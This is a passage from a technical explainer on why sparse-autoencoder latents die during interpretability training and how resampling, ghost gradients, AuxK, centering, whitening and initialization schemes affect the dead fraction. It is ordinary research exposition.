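$$(1-p)^T \approx e^{-pT}.$$

A latent that fires on average once in 10 million tokens looks dead in $e^{-1}$, or 37%, of 10-million-token windows and in $e^{-0.1}$, or 90%, of 1-million-token windows.

| Window | Used by | Looks dead if it fires once in 10 million tokens | Looks dead if it fires once in 1 million tokens |
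|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 90% | 37% |
| 2 million | Anthropic, for ghost gradients | 82% | 14% |
| 10 million | Templeton and colleagues; Gao and colleagues | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 102 million | Bricken and colleagues, for resampling | under 0.01% | practically never |

If a dictionary had 1,000 latents of the rarer kind, about 900 would count as dead over the shortest window and probably none over the longest.

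Real firings are not independent. A latent for Arabic script might fire on hundreds of tokens in one document and then on nothing for a long time. If firings come in bursts of ten, the sample contains a tenth as many separate chances to see the latent, and the 37% becomes 90% again. A few tokens from each of many documents are therefore better for counting dead latents than the same number of tokens from whole documents.

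The easiest way to check whether the 5,530 silent latents in the invented log are dead is to count again on ten times as much varied text. Any that fire this time are latents that fire only rarely.

### Why a silent latent stays silent

Write $u_i$ for latent $i$'s encoder row, $b_i$ for its encoder bias and $v_i$ for its decoder column. Before the nonlinearity its value is $h_i = u_i \cdot (x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_i$, called the pre-activation. In a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty, the gradients are

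$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i} = \lambda - 2\,v_i \cdot (x - \hat{x}), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial u_i} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i}\,\mathbf{1}[h_i > 0]\,(x - b_{\text{dec}}), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial v_i} = -2\,z_i\,(x - \hat{x}).$$

The first expression shows how a latent dies. Training strengthens its activation only if its decoder column aligns with the current reconstruction error closely enough that $v_i \cdot (x - \hat{x})$ is greater than $\lambda/2$. A random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to almost any error, so a latent whose direction is not yet useful usually gets weaker each time it fires.

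The other two expressions show why a dead latent doesn't recover. On a token where $h_i$ is negative, both the indicator and $z_i$ are zero, so neither the encoder row nor the decoder column changes. If this happens on every token, the latent stops training. It can come back only by chance, for example if the shared bias $b_{\text{dec}}$ moves far enough to make $h_i$ positive on some token.

In a TopK SAE, latents outside the top $k$ get no gradient. A latent can have a positive pre-activation on every token and still be dead, if $k$ other latents have larger ones each time.

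Whether latents die depends on the size and number of updates, so the training setup strongly affects it. Bricken and colleagues saw more latents die with a high learning rate, small batches, many tokens from the same document, repeated data or longer training. The choice of optimizer also mattered.

### Resampling, ghost gradients and AuxK

*Resampling* gives a dead latent a new position. Bricken and colleagues did this at steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 of a run of a million steps:

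1. Find the latents that have not fired in the previous 12,500 steps.
2. Compute the SAE's loss on 819,200 random activation vectors.
3. Draw one of these vectors for each dead latent, with probability proportional to the square of its loss. A vector with three times the loss of another is nine times as likely to be drawn.
4. Scale the vector to length one and make it the latent's decoder column.
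5. Point the encoder row the same way, at a fifth of the average length of the live latents' rows, and set the encoder bias to zero.
6. Clear the optimizer's stored averages for the changed parameters.

The short encoder row makes the new latent fire only weakly at first, and only on similar inputs, so it interferes less with the others. Even so, the loss jumped after each round, and training diverged if the rounds came too often. The method assumes that a latent died because its weights were poor, and that badly reconstructed inputs can be used to set better ones.

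*Ghost gradients* supply a dead latent's missing gradient without resetting its weights. During training, the method runs a second pass through the SAE using only the latents that haven't fired for 2 million tokens, with an exponential function in place of the ReLU. At a pre-activation of −2, the ReLU's value and slope are both zero, while the exponential's are both 0.14. The method then scales the dead latents' combined output to half the length of the reconstruction error and adds a loss for the difference between that output and the error. Because the scaled output is always shorter than the error, the gradient tends to raise the pre-activations until the latents fire again.

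Anthropic found that ghost gradients left very few dead latents, often none, but took about twice as much compute. Its later notes show how much a remedy for dead latents depends on the rest of the training setup. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (February 2024) reported a bug that had applied ghost gradients to every latent at the start of training, and fixing it made the training loss worse. The method had helped a lot on one-layer models but made little difference on larger ones. *Circuits Updates* (March 2024) then withdrew the recommendation to use ghost gradients, because other changes to training had eliminated the gains.

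*AuxK*, from Gao and colleagues, also trains dead latents on the reconstruction error, but only a limited number at a time. It takes the error $e = x - \hat{x}$ and rebuilds it from the $k_{\text{aux}}$ dead latents with the highest pre-activations:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = \|e - \hat{e}\|_2^2, \qquad \hat{e} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z_{\text{aux}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}.$$

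Here $z_{\text{aux}}$ is zero except for those latents. Typical settings are $k_{\text{aux}} = 512$ and $\alpha = 1/32$, and a latent counts as dead after 10 million tokens without activating. This adds only about 10% more computation, since the encoder has already computed the pre-activations.

Ghost gradients and AuxK are both based on the assumptions that a latent died for lack of a gradient and that the current error contains something worth learning. If the error is mostly noise, they will still produce live latents, but those latents will fit noise, so a falling dead fraction doesn't show that the revived latents have learned anything useful.

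### The large early dictionaries

In 2024, dead latents were one of the main obstacles to scaling. According to Anthropic's January notes, more than 50% of latents were dead in some very large SAEs, even with resampling. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (April 2024) described a recipe that left fewer than 1% of latents dead over 10 million samples, without resampling or ghost gradients. In this recipe, the encoder starts as the transpose of the decoder, the decoder columns can have any length (with the L1 penalty adjusted to match), and the penalty rises from zero over the first 5% of training. Anthropic did not test each change separately.

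A month later, Templeton and colleagues applied this recipe to Claude 3 Sonnet. In two of their three dictionaries, far more than 1% of the latents were dead.

| Dictionary | Latents | Dead over 10 million tokens | Live latents (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, "1M" | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, "4M" | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, "34M" | 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |
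| GPT-4, "16M" | 16 million | 7% | 15 million |

It is tempting to read the 65% as a sign that Claude 3 Sonnet had run out of features. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, comes close to this when it infers from the dead latents that the number of "actual features" is quite a bit lower than 34 million. As a count of usable latents, that is right. As a count of what the network represents, it doesn't follow, and the last column shows why. If the 4M dictionary had lost 35% of its latents because only 2.7 million features existed, the 34M dictionary should not have had more than four times as many live latents. (Nor does the larger number count features, since several latents can divide one feature between them.)

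The difference between the GPT-4 figure and the others can't be attributed to the models either. The window was the same, but almost everything else differed. OpenAI used TopK with AuxK, while the Claude dictionaries used an L1 penalty and a recipe with no revival step. The Claude dictionaries were trained on a layer halfway through the model, and the GPT-4 dictionary on one five sixths of the way through. Gao and colleagues' figure of 90% dead latents without countermeasures came from GPT-2 alone, so the recipe can greatly change the dead share in the same network.

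Even the three Claude dictionaries don't isolate the effect of width. Templeton and colleagues chose the number of training steps for the largest one to get the lowest loss from a fixed computing budget, rather than training it until it stopped changing. They expected better training to reduce the share of dead latents in each dictionary.

### Starting latents where they can fire

Later work at Anthropic put more effort into preventing latents from dying. *Circuits Updates* (January 2025) initializes each latent's encoder bias so that the latent fires on a fraction $10{,}000/m$ of a data sample, where $m$ is the number of latents. In the invented log, with 36,864 latents, every latent would initially fire on about 27% of tokens. The sparsity penalty rises from zero throughout training, so latents start out dense and gradually become more selective.

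The same recipe adds a small "pre-act loss" for latents that do not fire. In terms of the pre-activation $h_i$ and the latent's threshold $\theta_i$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_P = \lambda_P \sum_i \text{ReLU}(\theta_i - h_i)\,\|v_i\|_2.$$

This auxiliary loss gives a latent a gradient on every token where the latent is inactive, so even dead latents receive a training signal. Anthropic calls it extremely helpful against dead latents. Unlike AuxK, it doesn't include reconstruction error, so it pushes a latent to fire on whatever the input is. The main loss must then train the latent to be useful.

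Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (October 2025) goes a step further and builds the starting directions from data. The method, Data Point Initialization, picks one random activation vector $x$ per latent, subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the chosen vectors, and mixes in a random vector $r$:

$$u_i = s\,(x - \mu) + (1 - s)\,r, \qquad W_{\text{dec}} = W_{\text{enc}}^{\top}.$$

With $s = 0.8$, an SAE with 524,000 latents trained on a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 had about 17% fewer active latents per token and about 4% less squared error. Anthropic doesn't report what share of latents were dead in these runs, so the result is evidence that the method improves sparsity and reconstruction, but not yet that it reduces the number of dead latents. The reasoning behind the method is still relevant to dead latents, because activations fill some directions much more densely than others, and a latent that starts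 in an empty region has few chances to fire. In Simon and colleagues' AlphaFold3 runs, even an auxiliary loss failed because of the shape of the activations.

### Nearly dead latents with a shared direction

A training run can have no dead latents and still leave most of its dictionary almost unused. In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, Nanda (2023) trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on the 2,048 MLP neurons of a one-layer language model. None of the latents was completely dead, but about 60% fired on fewer than one token in 10,000 and formed a separate hump in the histogram of densities. Bricken and colleagues had seen a similar "ultralow density cluster" and suspected that training had produced it.

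Nanda then found that the encoder rows in the cluster were almost parallel. 97.5% of them had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with their average. Although these latents rarely fired, 95% of them fired together on one input. But their decoder columns pointed in many different directions. Removing the whole cluster lowered the loss recovered only from 92% to 91%.

A second SAE with a different random seed had a cluster along the same direction, with a cosine of 0.96 between the two clusters' averages. Nanda took this as a sign that the direction was "a true thing about the model" and not an artifact of the autoencoder, but could not work out what it meant. The texts that activated it most had no clear pattern, and it did not match any small set of neurons or the average activation. When Nanda trained a new SAE with weights forced to be perpendicular to the direction, another cluster of ultra-rare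 latents formed along a different one.

But both SAEs had the same architecture, the same L1 penalty and the same activations, and changing the seed rules out none of these as the source of the shared direction. A reader's comment under Nanda's post suggested how. Suppose a latent has found no use and every update makes it fire less. The best encoder row for firing as rarely as possible is one that puts nearly all the data on the negative side of its boundary:

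$$\min_{u}\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{ReLU}(u \cdot x + b)\big].$$

This problem doesn't depend on the decoder column, so all useless latents could converge on a similar encoder row while their decoder columns stayed scattered. The problem depends on the data, not the seed, so the row would recur across seeds. There may also be several such boundaries, which would explain the second cluster.

Anthropic's February 2024 notes identified the direction. The cluster's encoder rows put almost all their weight on a small number of neurons that are only weakly active across the whole dataset. The SAE subtracts $b_{\text{dec}}$ before encoding, so for each of these neurons the encoder receives a nearly constant value $c_j$. Whenever training makes a latent's activation smaller, it moves the weight on neuron $j$ a little way in the direction of $-c_j$. These small steps always have the same sign, so they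 add up, and the neurons together contribute something like

$$\sum_j u_{ij}\,c_j \approx -\kappa \sum_j c_j^2 \qquad (\kappa > 0)$$

to the pre-activation. This is a negative constant, which does the same job as a more negative bias. Ordinary latents have similar weights on these neurons but also large weights elsewhere. The useless latents have little else left, so their encoder rows look alike. On this account, the cluster consists of latents that the L1 penalty suppressed before they found a useful direction.

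Nanda's inference was right in one small respect, because the shared direction depends partly on which neurons are weakly active, and that is a fact about the language model. But neither the cluster's existence nor its 60% share of the dictionary shows that the model represents an important variable in that direction.

Anthropic presents this explanation as a potential account, with some of its implications confirmed on larger models. It doesn't explain why Nanda's rare latents began to fire more often late in training, after about 1.6 billion tokens, even though dying latents should fire less often. That result is harder to interpret because Nanda had been reinitializing every latent with a density below one in 100,000 at regular intervals, and a bug left the decoder columns free to change length. A direct test would be to retrain the same SAE without subtracting $b_{\text{dec}}$ from its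 input and see whether the encoder rows still line up. Anthropic's April recipe dropped the subtraction, but it changed too many other things to serve as that test.

The cluster is easy to detect in a histogram of $\log_{10} p_i$, where it forms a second hump at the low end. Where the two humps overlapped, Bricken and colleagues separated them with the help of the encoder bias and the dot product $u_i \cdot v_i$, which was close to 1 for latents in the main hump and spread widely around 0 for the ultra-rare ones.

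### Dead latents when the features are known

SynthSAEBench can test whether dead latents mean that a network has no more features for the SAE to learn, because the features in its data are known. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built artificial 768-dimensional activations from 16,384 features, with correlations and hierarchies among them, and trained SAEs with only 4,096 latents. There were four features for every latent, so a shortage of features could not explain any dead latents.

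At an L0 of 15, well below the data's true average of 34 active features, dead latents increased in BatchTopK SAEs and even more in Matryoshka SAEs, although both had an auxiliary loss to revive them. These latents still fired occasionally, but much less often than once per window of 1 million samples.

These latents are unlikely to have been detectors for very rare features. The benchmark's rarest feature is set to occur in about one sample in 2,000, or about 500 times per window, so a latent that fires less than once in a million samples is not a working detector for any of the benchmark's features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the SAEs are settling into poor local minima, meaning solutions that small adjustments can't improve even though better ones exist.

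A revival loss can also train dead latents on the wrong error, as happened with the Matryoshka SAEs. The first 128 latents of such an SAE must reconstruct the input on their own, which leaves a large error, but standard AuxK trains every dead latent on the much smaller error of the full dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave each nested part its own auxiliary loss, based on that part's error. Fewer latents died and the SAEs recovered the features better, especially at low L0, though some dead latents remained.

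Across architectures, however, a lower dead fraction did not go with better latents. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their active latents one after another, had no dead latents in any setting and the best reconstruction, but their latents matched the true features poorly. Matryoshka SAEs had the worst dead-latent problem at low L0 but the best feature recovery overall.

### What a low dead fraction proves after revival

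AuxK also complicates the count because it changes the quantity being logged. A latent that hasn't fired for 10 million tokens receives extra gradient until it fires, so counting dead latents over 10 million tokens at the end of training mostly measures whether the auxiliary loss worked. Gao and colleagues point out that this sets a minimum density of roughly one firing per 10 million tokens. They saw no separate hump of ultra-rare latents in their histograms, but because of that minimum, its absence is weaker evidence than it would be in a run without AuxK.

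A low dead fraction means that little of the dictionary is idle. This is useful in practice, because Gao and colleagues found that having many dead latents made the reconstruction substantially worse and wasted computation. But the live latents may still be meaningless, as the experiments with frozen encoders showed.

There is some evidence that revived latents can carry useful content. Bricken and colleagues found that resampling lowered the total loss and increased the number of latents in the main hump of the histogram, almost all of which seemed interpretable. But Anthropic saw no improvement in loss from resampling or ghost gradients once its April 2024 recipe kept nearly all latents alive without them. Revival seems to help most where the original training was bad. These results are for whole dictionaries, so they don't show whether a particular revived latent is useful.

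To test whether revived latents are as useful as the others, a researcher can record which latents the training code flagged as dead at any point and compare them with latents of similar density that it never flagged. Removing each group in turn shows how much it contributes to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. If the revived group contributes little, a dead fraction near zero overstates how much of the dictionary is in use. A large contribution to the reconstruction wouldn't be enough to show that the revived latents are as useful, because AuxK trained them to fit the leftover error. They would also have to match the others on labeled concepts and recur as often when the dictionary is retrained with a new seed.

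## Why some layers leave most latents dead

Simon and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents, 64 of them active per token, on networks for language, images, proteins and DNA. The same recipe left almost no dead latents on GPT-2 but 72% dead on AlphaFold3. Most of that gap can appear within a single network, so subject matter doesn't explain it. In ESM3, a protein language model, more than 80% of latents died in early layers and fewer than 20% in later ones.

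The cause must be something that differs between layers. It acts early, since most latents in the worst layers are already dead at initialization. Simon and colleagues count a latent as dead if it never activates on 100,000 held-out examples, a much shorter window than any in the previous section. Their death rates level off at about that length, though, so few of the latents they count as dead can be ones that just activate rarely.

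### A constant shift and a varying signal

At initialization the SAE's biases are zero, so latent $i$'s pre-activation is just the dot product of its encoder row $u_i$ with the activation vector $x$. Splitting $x$ into the mean activation $\mu$ and the deviation from it gives

$$h_i = \underbrace{u_i \cdot \mu}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{u_i \cdot (x - \mu)}_{\text{signal}}.$$

The shift is the same on every token. Only the signal depends on what the token is.

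Suppose one dimension is always close to 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If a latent's random starting weight on the large dimension is +0.01, that dimension adds about 10 to its signal on every token. The other dimensions typically change the signal by only about 1, so the latent fires on every token. With a weight of −0.01, the large dimension subtracts about 10 and the latent never fires. Whether a latent fires depends on the input only if its weight on the large dimension is very close to zero.

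A latent with a large negative shift dies because no token makes its pre-activation positive (death by ReLU). In a TopK SAE, a latent with positive pre-activations can also die, because the latents with the largest positive shifts fill all $k$ places on every token (death by TopK competition).

### From outlier severity to a death rate

Simon and colleagues derive the death rate from the relative size of shift and signal. Each encoder row starts as a random vector of length one. In $d$ dimensions, its dot product with a fixed vector $v$ behaves like a draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\|v\|/\sqrt{d}$. The shifts of different latents therefore have a standard deviation of $\|\mu\|/\sqrt{d}$. The signal has a typical standard deviation of $\|\sigma\|/\sqrt{d}$, where the vector $\sigma$ lists the standard deviation of each dimension. The $\sqrt{d}$ cancels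 in the ratio, which is the outlier severity:

$$\gamma = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\|\sigma\|}.$$

With 2,304 dimensions, the example above has $\|\mu\| = 1{,}000$ and $\|\sigma\| \approx 48$, so $\gamma \approx 21$.

A latent with a negative shift survives if its signal outweighs the shift on at least one of $N$ tokens. The largest of $N$ normal draws is roughly $C = \Phi^{-1}(1 - 1/N)$ standard deviations above the mean, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution below $z$. For 100,000 tokens, $C = 4.26$. The share of latents whose shift is too negative for any of these tokens to overcome is

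$$P(\text{dead by ReLU}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

The TopK competition sets a bar above zero. When $\gamma$ is large, nearly the same $k$ latents win on every token, so any other latent has to reach the level that only $k$ of the $n$ shifts exceed. That level is $t_k = \Phi^{-1}(1 - k/n)$ standard deviations, or 2.42 for $k = 64$ and $n = 8{,}192$, and the death rate becomes

$$P(\text{dead by TopK}) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

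At $\gamma = 5$, $C/\gamma$ is 0.85. The formulas give $\Phi(-0.85) \approx 20\%$ and $\Phi(2.42 - 0.85) \approx 94\%$.

| Outlier severity γ | Never positive (ReLU) | Never among the top 64 (TopK) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 3% (rough) |
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| Limit for very large γ | 50% | 99.2% |

The columns overlap, because a latent that is never positive is also never selected. The TopK approximation is good only when $\gamma$ is above about 3. In the limit of large $\gamma$, half of the latents point away from the mean, and TopK always selects the 64 that point most directly towards it.

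Sample length makes little difference here. At $\gamma = 5$, increasing the sample from 10,000 tokens to a million raises $C$ from 3.72 to 4.75 and lowers the share of latents that are dead because of the ReLU only from 23% to 17%. Most of these latents will therefore still be dead in a recount on more text, even though such a recount is good at revealing rare latents.

### The formula on 454 layers

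Simon and colleagues first checked the formulas on artificial data, where they could set $\gamma$ directly. The share of dead latents rose steadily with $\gamma$ and followed the predicted curves, whether they raised $\gamma$ by enlarging the mean or by shrinking the variation. The pattern also held for dictionaries 10 to 100 times the input dimension and for 5 to 100 active latents.

They then measured $\gamma$ in 454 layers from 19 real networks and compared it with death rates at initialization. The rank correlation was 0.82 for death by ReLU and 0.89 for death by TopK, with nothing fitted to the data. Neighboring layers of a network resemble each other, so this is weaker evidence than 454 independent cases would be, but the relationship held within and across families of networks.

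Real layers sometimes have fewer dead latents than the formula predicts. In ESM3's layer 29, the largest signal among 100,000 examples is typically 8 standard deviations rather than 4.3, because a few tokens have extreme values. Those tokens activate latents that the formula counts as dead. Layers like this had 5–15% fewer latents dead by ReLU than predicted.

Anyone who measures $\gamma$ should first rescale each token's activation vector to a common size. The vector's size doesn't affect which latents win, because doubling the vector doubles every latent's pre-activation. But differences in size between tokens inflate $\sigma$ and make the measured $\gamma$ too small. In the image network DINOv3-7B, rescaling raised $\gamma$ by a factor of up to 17. Without it, layers with higher measured $\gamma$ had fewer dead latents, the reverse of the true relationship.

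### What the large dimensions do for the network

In language models, the offset seems to have a function. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, found a few dimensions with persistently large values on most tokens in Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS. They argue that these dimensions control the scale of the others through RMSNorm, a step that divides an activation vector by the root mean square of its entries:

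$$y_j = g_j\,\frac{x_j}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_m x_m^2}},$$

where $g_j$ is a learned weight for dimension $j$.

If one of 2,304 entries of size 1 changes to 48, the root mean square rises from 1 to about 1.41, and dividing by it shrinks every other entry by 29%. The large entry may still add little to the output. Qiu and colleagues found learned weights as low as 0.006 on such dimensions, compared with an average near 1. After the division, a weight of 0.006 would reduce the 48 to about 0.2.

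They tested the idea by training models with 2 billion parameters. In an ordinary transformer, capping every activation at 10 or at 100 made training diverge. In a model whose attention layers had a learned gate to do their rescaling directly, training did not diverge with a cap of 10, though the final loss was 0.003 worse. Without a cap, adding a similar gate after each RMSNorm of the gated model cut the largest activation from 2,800 to 430 and improved the loss by 0.006. These differences in loss are small, but the results fit the view that the model needs the rescaling rather than the large values themselves.

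When these dimensions cause latents to die, the dead fraction traces back to a way the network learned to control scale. The dimensions carry almost no information about the particular token. Qiu and colleagues studied only language models, so their work doesn't show whether the large dimensions in AlphaFold3 also control scale.

### Why training rarely repairs the offset

If training moved $b_{\text{dec}}$, the bias that the SAE subtracts from its input, to $\mu$, every shift would vanish. Training does move the bias toward $\mu$, but slowly. On Simon and colleagues' artificial data, the bias covered 99% of the distance within about 200,000 steps when $\gamma$ was 5 or less. When $\gamma$ was about 20, it had covered 90% after 2 million steps. When $\gamma$ was 30 or more, it had covered only 50–70% after 2 million steps, and 75–90% of the latents were still dead.

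The live latents learn to reconstruct the mean before the bias does. A weight's gradient grows with the size of the input, so a very small change in a weight can account for a mean of 1,000, while the bias has to move the full distance. Once the live latents reconstruct the mean, little consistent error remains to push the bias. When Simon and colleagues froze all the weights at $\gamma = 20$, the bias covered 99% of the distance in about 120,000 steps, but when the weights trained too, it had covered only 87% after a million.

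The absolute size of the mean therefore affects recovery, even though only the ratio $\gamma$ affects the initial death rate. One layer of ESM3 and one of AlphaFold3 both had a $\gamma$ of about 15 and started with about 98% of latents dead. The mean activation was about 500 long in ESM3 and 80,000 in AlphaFold3. After the same amount of training, the dead share was 83% in ESM3 and still 98% in AlphaFold3. (These runs are separate from the one behind the 72%.)

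Latents that die because TopK does not select them recover faster. At $\gamma = 20$, most revived within 200,000 steps, because the selected latents first learned to reconstruct the mean and then became less active, which lowered the activation the others needed to be selected. Freezing the bias made almost no difference to this recovery, but it left every latent that had died by ReLU permanently dead.

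The updates that lower the bar by making the winners less active also kill some other live latents by pushing them below zero. At $\gamma = 20$, these new deaths offset about half of the revivals, and at 30 and above they offset nearly all of them. The dead fraction in a training log can therefore stay flat while many latents die and revive.

This explains why AuxK, the loss that trains dead latents on the leftover error, helps only partly. It applies a ReLU, so it gives no gradient to a latent whose pre-activation is negative. It doesn't make the bias learn faster either. It does train latents whose pre-activations are positive but too small to be selected, so fewer of them fall below zero as the selection threshold drops. At a $\gamma$ of 10 to 20, such latents account for many of the lasting deaths, and AuxK can make the difference between full recovery and permanent death. At 30 and above,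 most of the latents with negative pre-activations started that way, so AuxK can't train them.

### Centering the activations

Mean-centering fixes this by setting $b_{\text{dec}}$ to the mean before training starts, which removes the shift from the pre-activation and adds no computation at run time. At initialization, it reduced the share of dead latents from 83% to nearly zero on ESM3 and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. After training on a middle layer of ESM3 with $\gamma \approx 8$, about 75% of latents were dead without centering, about 25% with AuxK, and almost none with centering.

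Bricken et al. and Gao et al. centered their activations, but later Anthropic recipes omitted this step. An offset is therefore one possible reason that 65% of the latents in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary were dead, though confirming this would require measuring $\gamma$ at that layer.

Centering also produced more useful latents. Simon and colleagues compared SAEs trained on the same layer of ESM3 by counting how many of 187 biological concepts from a protein database had at least one latent that detected them with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) above 0.7.

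| Latents | Concepts found without centering | Concepts found with centering |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

The smallest centered dictionary found more concepts than an uncentered one four times its size. The network was the same in every row, so anyone who treated the uncentered results as a measure of what ESM3 represents would have badly underestimated it. The 127 isn't a full count either, because Simon and colleagues tested only 187 concepts from a list of 833. They chose those 187 because a related network had already shown moderate success on them.

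The arithmetic mean can be the wrong center because a few tokens with enormous activations can pull it far from the typical token. This happened in 4 of the 19 networks. Simon and colleagues recommend subtracting the geometric median by default. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the activation vectors, so a few extreme tokens hardly move it. On one layer of DINOv3-B, 58% of latents were dead at initialization without centering, 92% after subtracting the arithmetic mean, and none after subtracting the geometric median.

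A centered SAE can have no dead latents only because it isn't sparse, which is also a failure. Centered JumpReLU SAEs on AlphaFold3 and on Evo1, a DNA network, had no dead latents, but more than 640 were active at once, over ten times the target of 64.

### When most of the variance lies in a few directions

Evo1 was also the only network where centering failed on a middle layer with TopK SAEs. At initialization without centering, ReLU set 17% of latents to zero on every input, and another 79% never ranked in the top k. Centering eliminated the first group, but 73% of latents still never ranked in the top k, and about 58% were dead after training.

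The reason is the shape of the activation cloud. Let $e_j$ be its principal directions, the perpendicular axes along which it varies, and let $\lambda_j$ be the variance along each. After centering, latent $i$'s pre-activation has the variance

$$\text{Var}(h_i) = \sum_j \lambda_j\,(u_i \cdot e_j)^2.$$

In Evo1's middle layer, 4 of 4,096 principal directions hold 99% of the variance. A latent whose encoder row aligns with those four has large positive values on some tokens, while the others stay close to zero and keep ranking too low to be selected. Even a latent with moderate variance can die if it peaks on the same tokens as a stronger one, because the stronger one always ranks higher.

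Effective rank measures how concentrated the variance is. With $p_j = \lambda_j / \sum_m \lambda_m$ as each direction's share, Simon and colleagues define it as

$$r_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j \ln p_j\Big).$$

If the variance is spread evenly over $m$ directions, the effective rank is $m$. Evo1 has an effective rank of about 3, or 0.07% of the dimensions.

*Whitening* makes the variance equal in every direction by rotating the centered activations onto their principal directions and dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. Simon and colleagues also applied partial whitening, which replaces each variance $\lambda_j$ with $\lambda_j^{1-\alpha}$, so that $\alpha = 1$ is full whitening. In Evo1, the share of dead latents fell steadily from 73% at $\alpha = 0$ to zero at about $\alpha = 0.6$. Scaling each original dimension separately lowered the share only to 49%, because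 it leaves the dimensions correlated.

The table shows death rates at initialization for the layer of each network where centering worked least well.

| Network (layer) | Effective rank, % of dimensions | Dead, raw | Dead, centered | Dead, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo1 (14) | 0.07 | 95.9% | 73.0% | 0% |
| DINOv3-7B (1) | 0.12 | 74.6% | 23.5% | 0% |
| ESM2-3B (1) | 1.22 | 98.1% | 25.7% | 0% |
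| DINOv2-L (1) | 1.30 | 55.8% | 2.3% | 0% |
| ESM3 (1) | 1.44 | 98.9% | 20.8% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (4) | 1.80 | 61.4% | 0% | 0% |
| AlphaFold3 | 8.13 | 99.0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| ModernBERT (5) | 37.63 | 67.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-2 (11) | 45.53 | 32.7% | 0% | 0% |

Simon and colleagues conclude that centering is not enough when the effective rank is below about 2% of the dimensions. But centering worked well on three of the eight networks in their full list that fall below that threshold. Their results suggest that centering is likely to be enough above 2% and may or may not be enough below it.

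Whitening can make an SAE's reconstructions less accurate. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, trained SAEs with and without it on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. For TopK SAEs, average explained variance fell from 0.837 to 0.794, while the accuracy of single-latent probes rose from 0.754 to 0.809. ReLU SAEs showed the same pattern and also became better at removing spurious correlations, but TopK SAEs didn't improve significantly on that test. Sarawatula and Klindt suspect that whitening makes the dictionary use some of its capacity for directions that contain only noise.

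Simon and colleagues raise the related worry that whitening makes the loss penalize errors in directions with almost no variance as heavily as errors in high-variance directions. Sarawatula and Klindt avoided this particular problem by converting the reconstruction back to the original coordinates before computing the error, so their benchmark gains are not evidence that changing the loss helps.

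### Attention outputs

The share of latents that die depends on where in the network the activations come from. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) found that dictionaries for MLP layers had many dead latents even without a sparsity penalty, while dictionaries for the residual stream could have at least four times as many latents as dimensions before any died. It suggested that an MLP's nonlinearity leaves a large part of the space unused, and that latents can get stuck there.

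Wang, Ge and colleagues make a similar argument for attention layers in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025, revised 2026). In several families of language models, the effective rank of attention outputs is only about 60% of the number of dimensions, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. An attention layer's parallel heads all write to the same output, and Wang and colleagues attribute the low rank to overlap between the subspaces that different heads write to.

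Wang and colleagues compared effective rank with the share of dead latents in a public collection of 256 dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B. He, Shu and colleagues (2024), who describe the collection in *Llama Scope*, had used no revival loss because dead latents were "rarely an issue" for them. Across the collection's SAEs with 32,768 latents and an L0 of 50, a lower effective rank went with a larger dead share. Wang and colleagues then trained their own SAEs on the same model, and the table gives the dead share for those with 32,768 latents.

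| Activations (effective rank of 4,096) | Dead at L0 = 32 | Dead at L0 = 64 | Dead at L0 = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 7, attention (2,351) | 90% | 76% | 57% |
| Layer 15, attention (2,506) | 80% | 55% | 26% |
| Layer 23, attention (2,654) | 70% | 57% | 39% |
| Layer 7, residual (3,664) | 7% | 0.06% | 0% |
| Layer 15, residual (3,611) | 46% | 8% | 0.1% |
| Layer 23, residual (3,634) | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

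In every layer and at every L0, more latents died on the attention output than on the residual stream. But effective rank can't be the whole explanation. The residual streams of layers 15 and 23 have almost the same effective rank, yet 46% of latents died in layer 15 and 0.3% in layer 23 at an L0 of 32. Layer 23 has the highest effective rank among the attention outputs, but at an L0 of 128 more latents died there than in layer 15. Wang and colleagues call the connection between effective rank and dead latents a strong correlation and leave the causal mechanism open.

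Their remedy, *Active Subspace Initialization*, leaves the data and the loss alone and changes only the starting directions:

1. Subtract the mean from a batch of activations and compute the principal directions.
2. Keep the strongest ones, 768 of 4,096 by default, as the columns of a matrix $V$.
3. Project every decoder column onto them: $v_i \leftarrow V V^{\top} v_i$.
4. Start the encoder as the transpose of the decoder.

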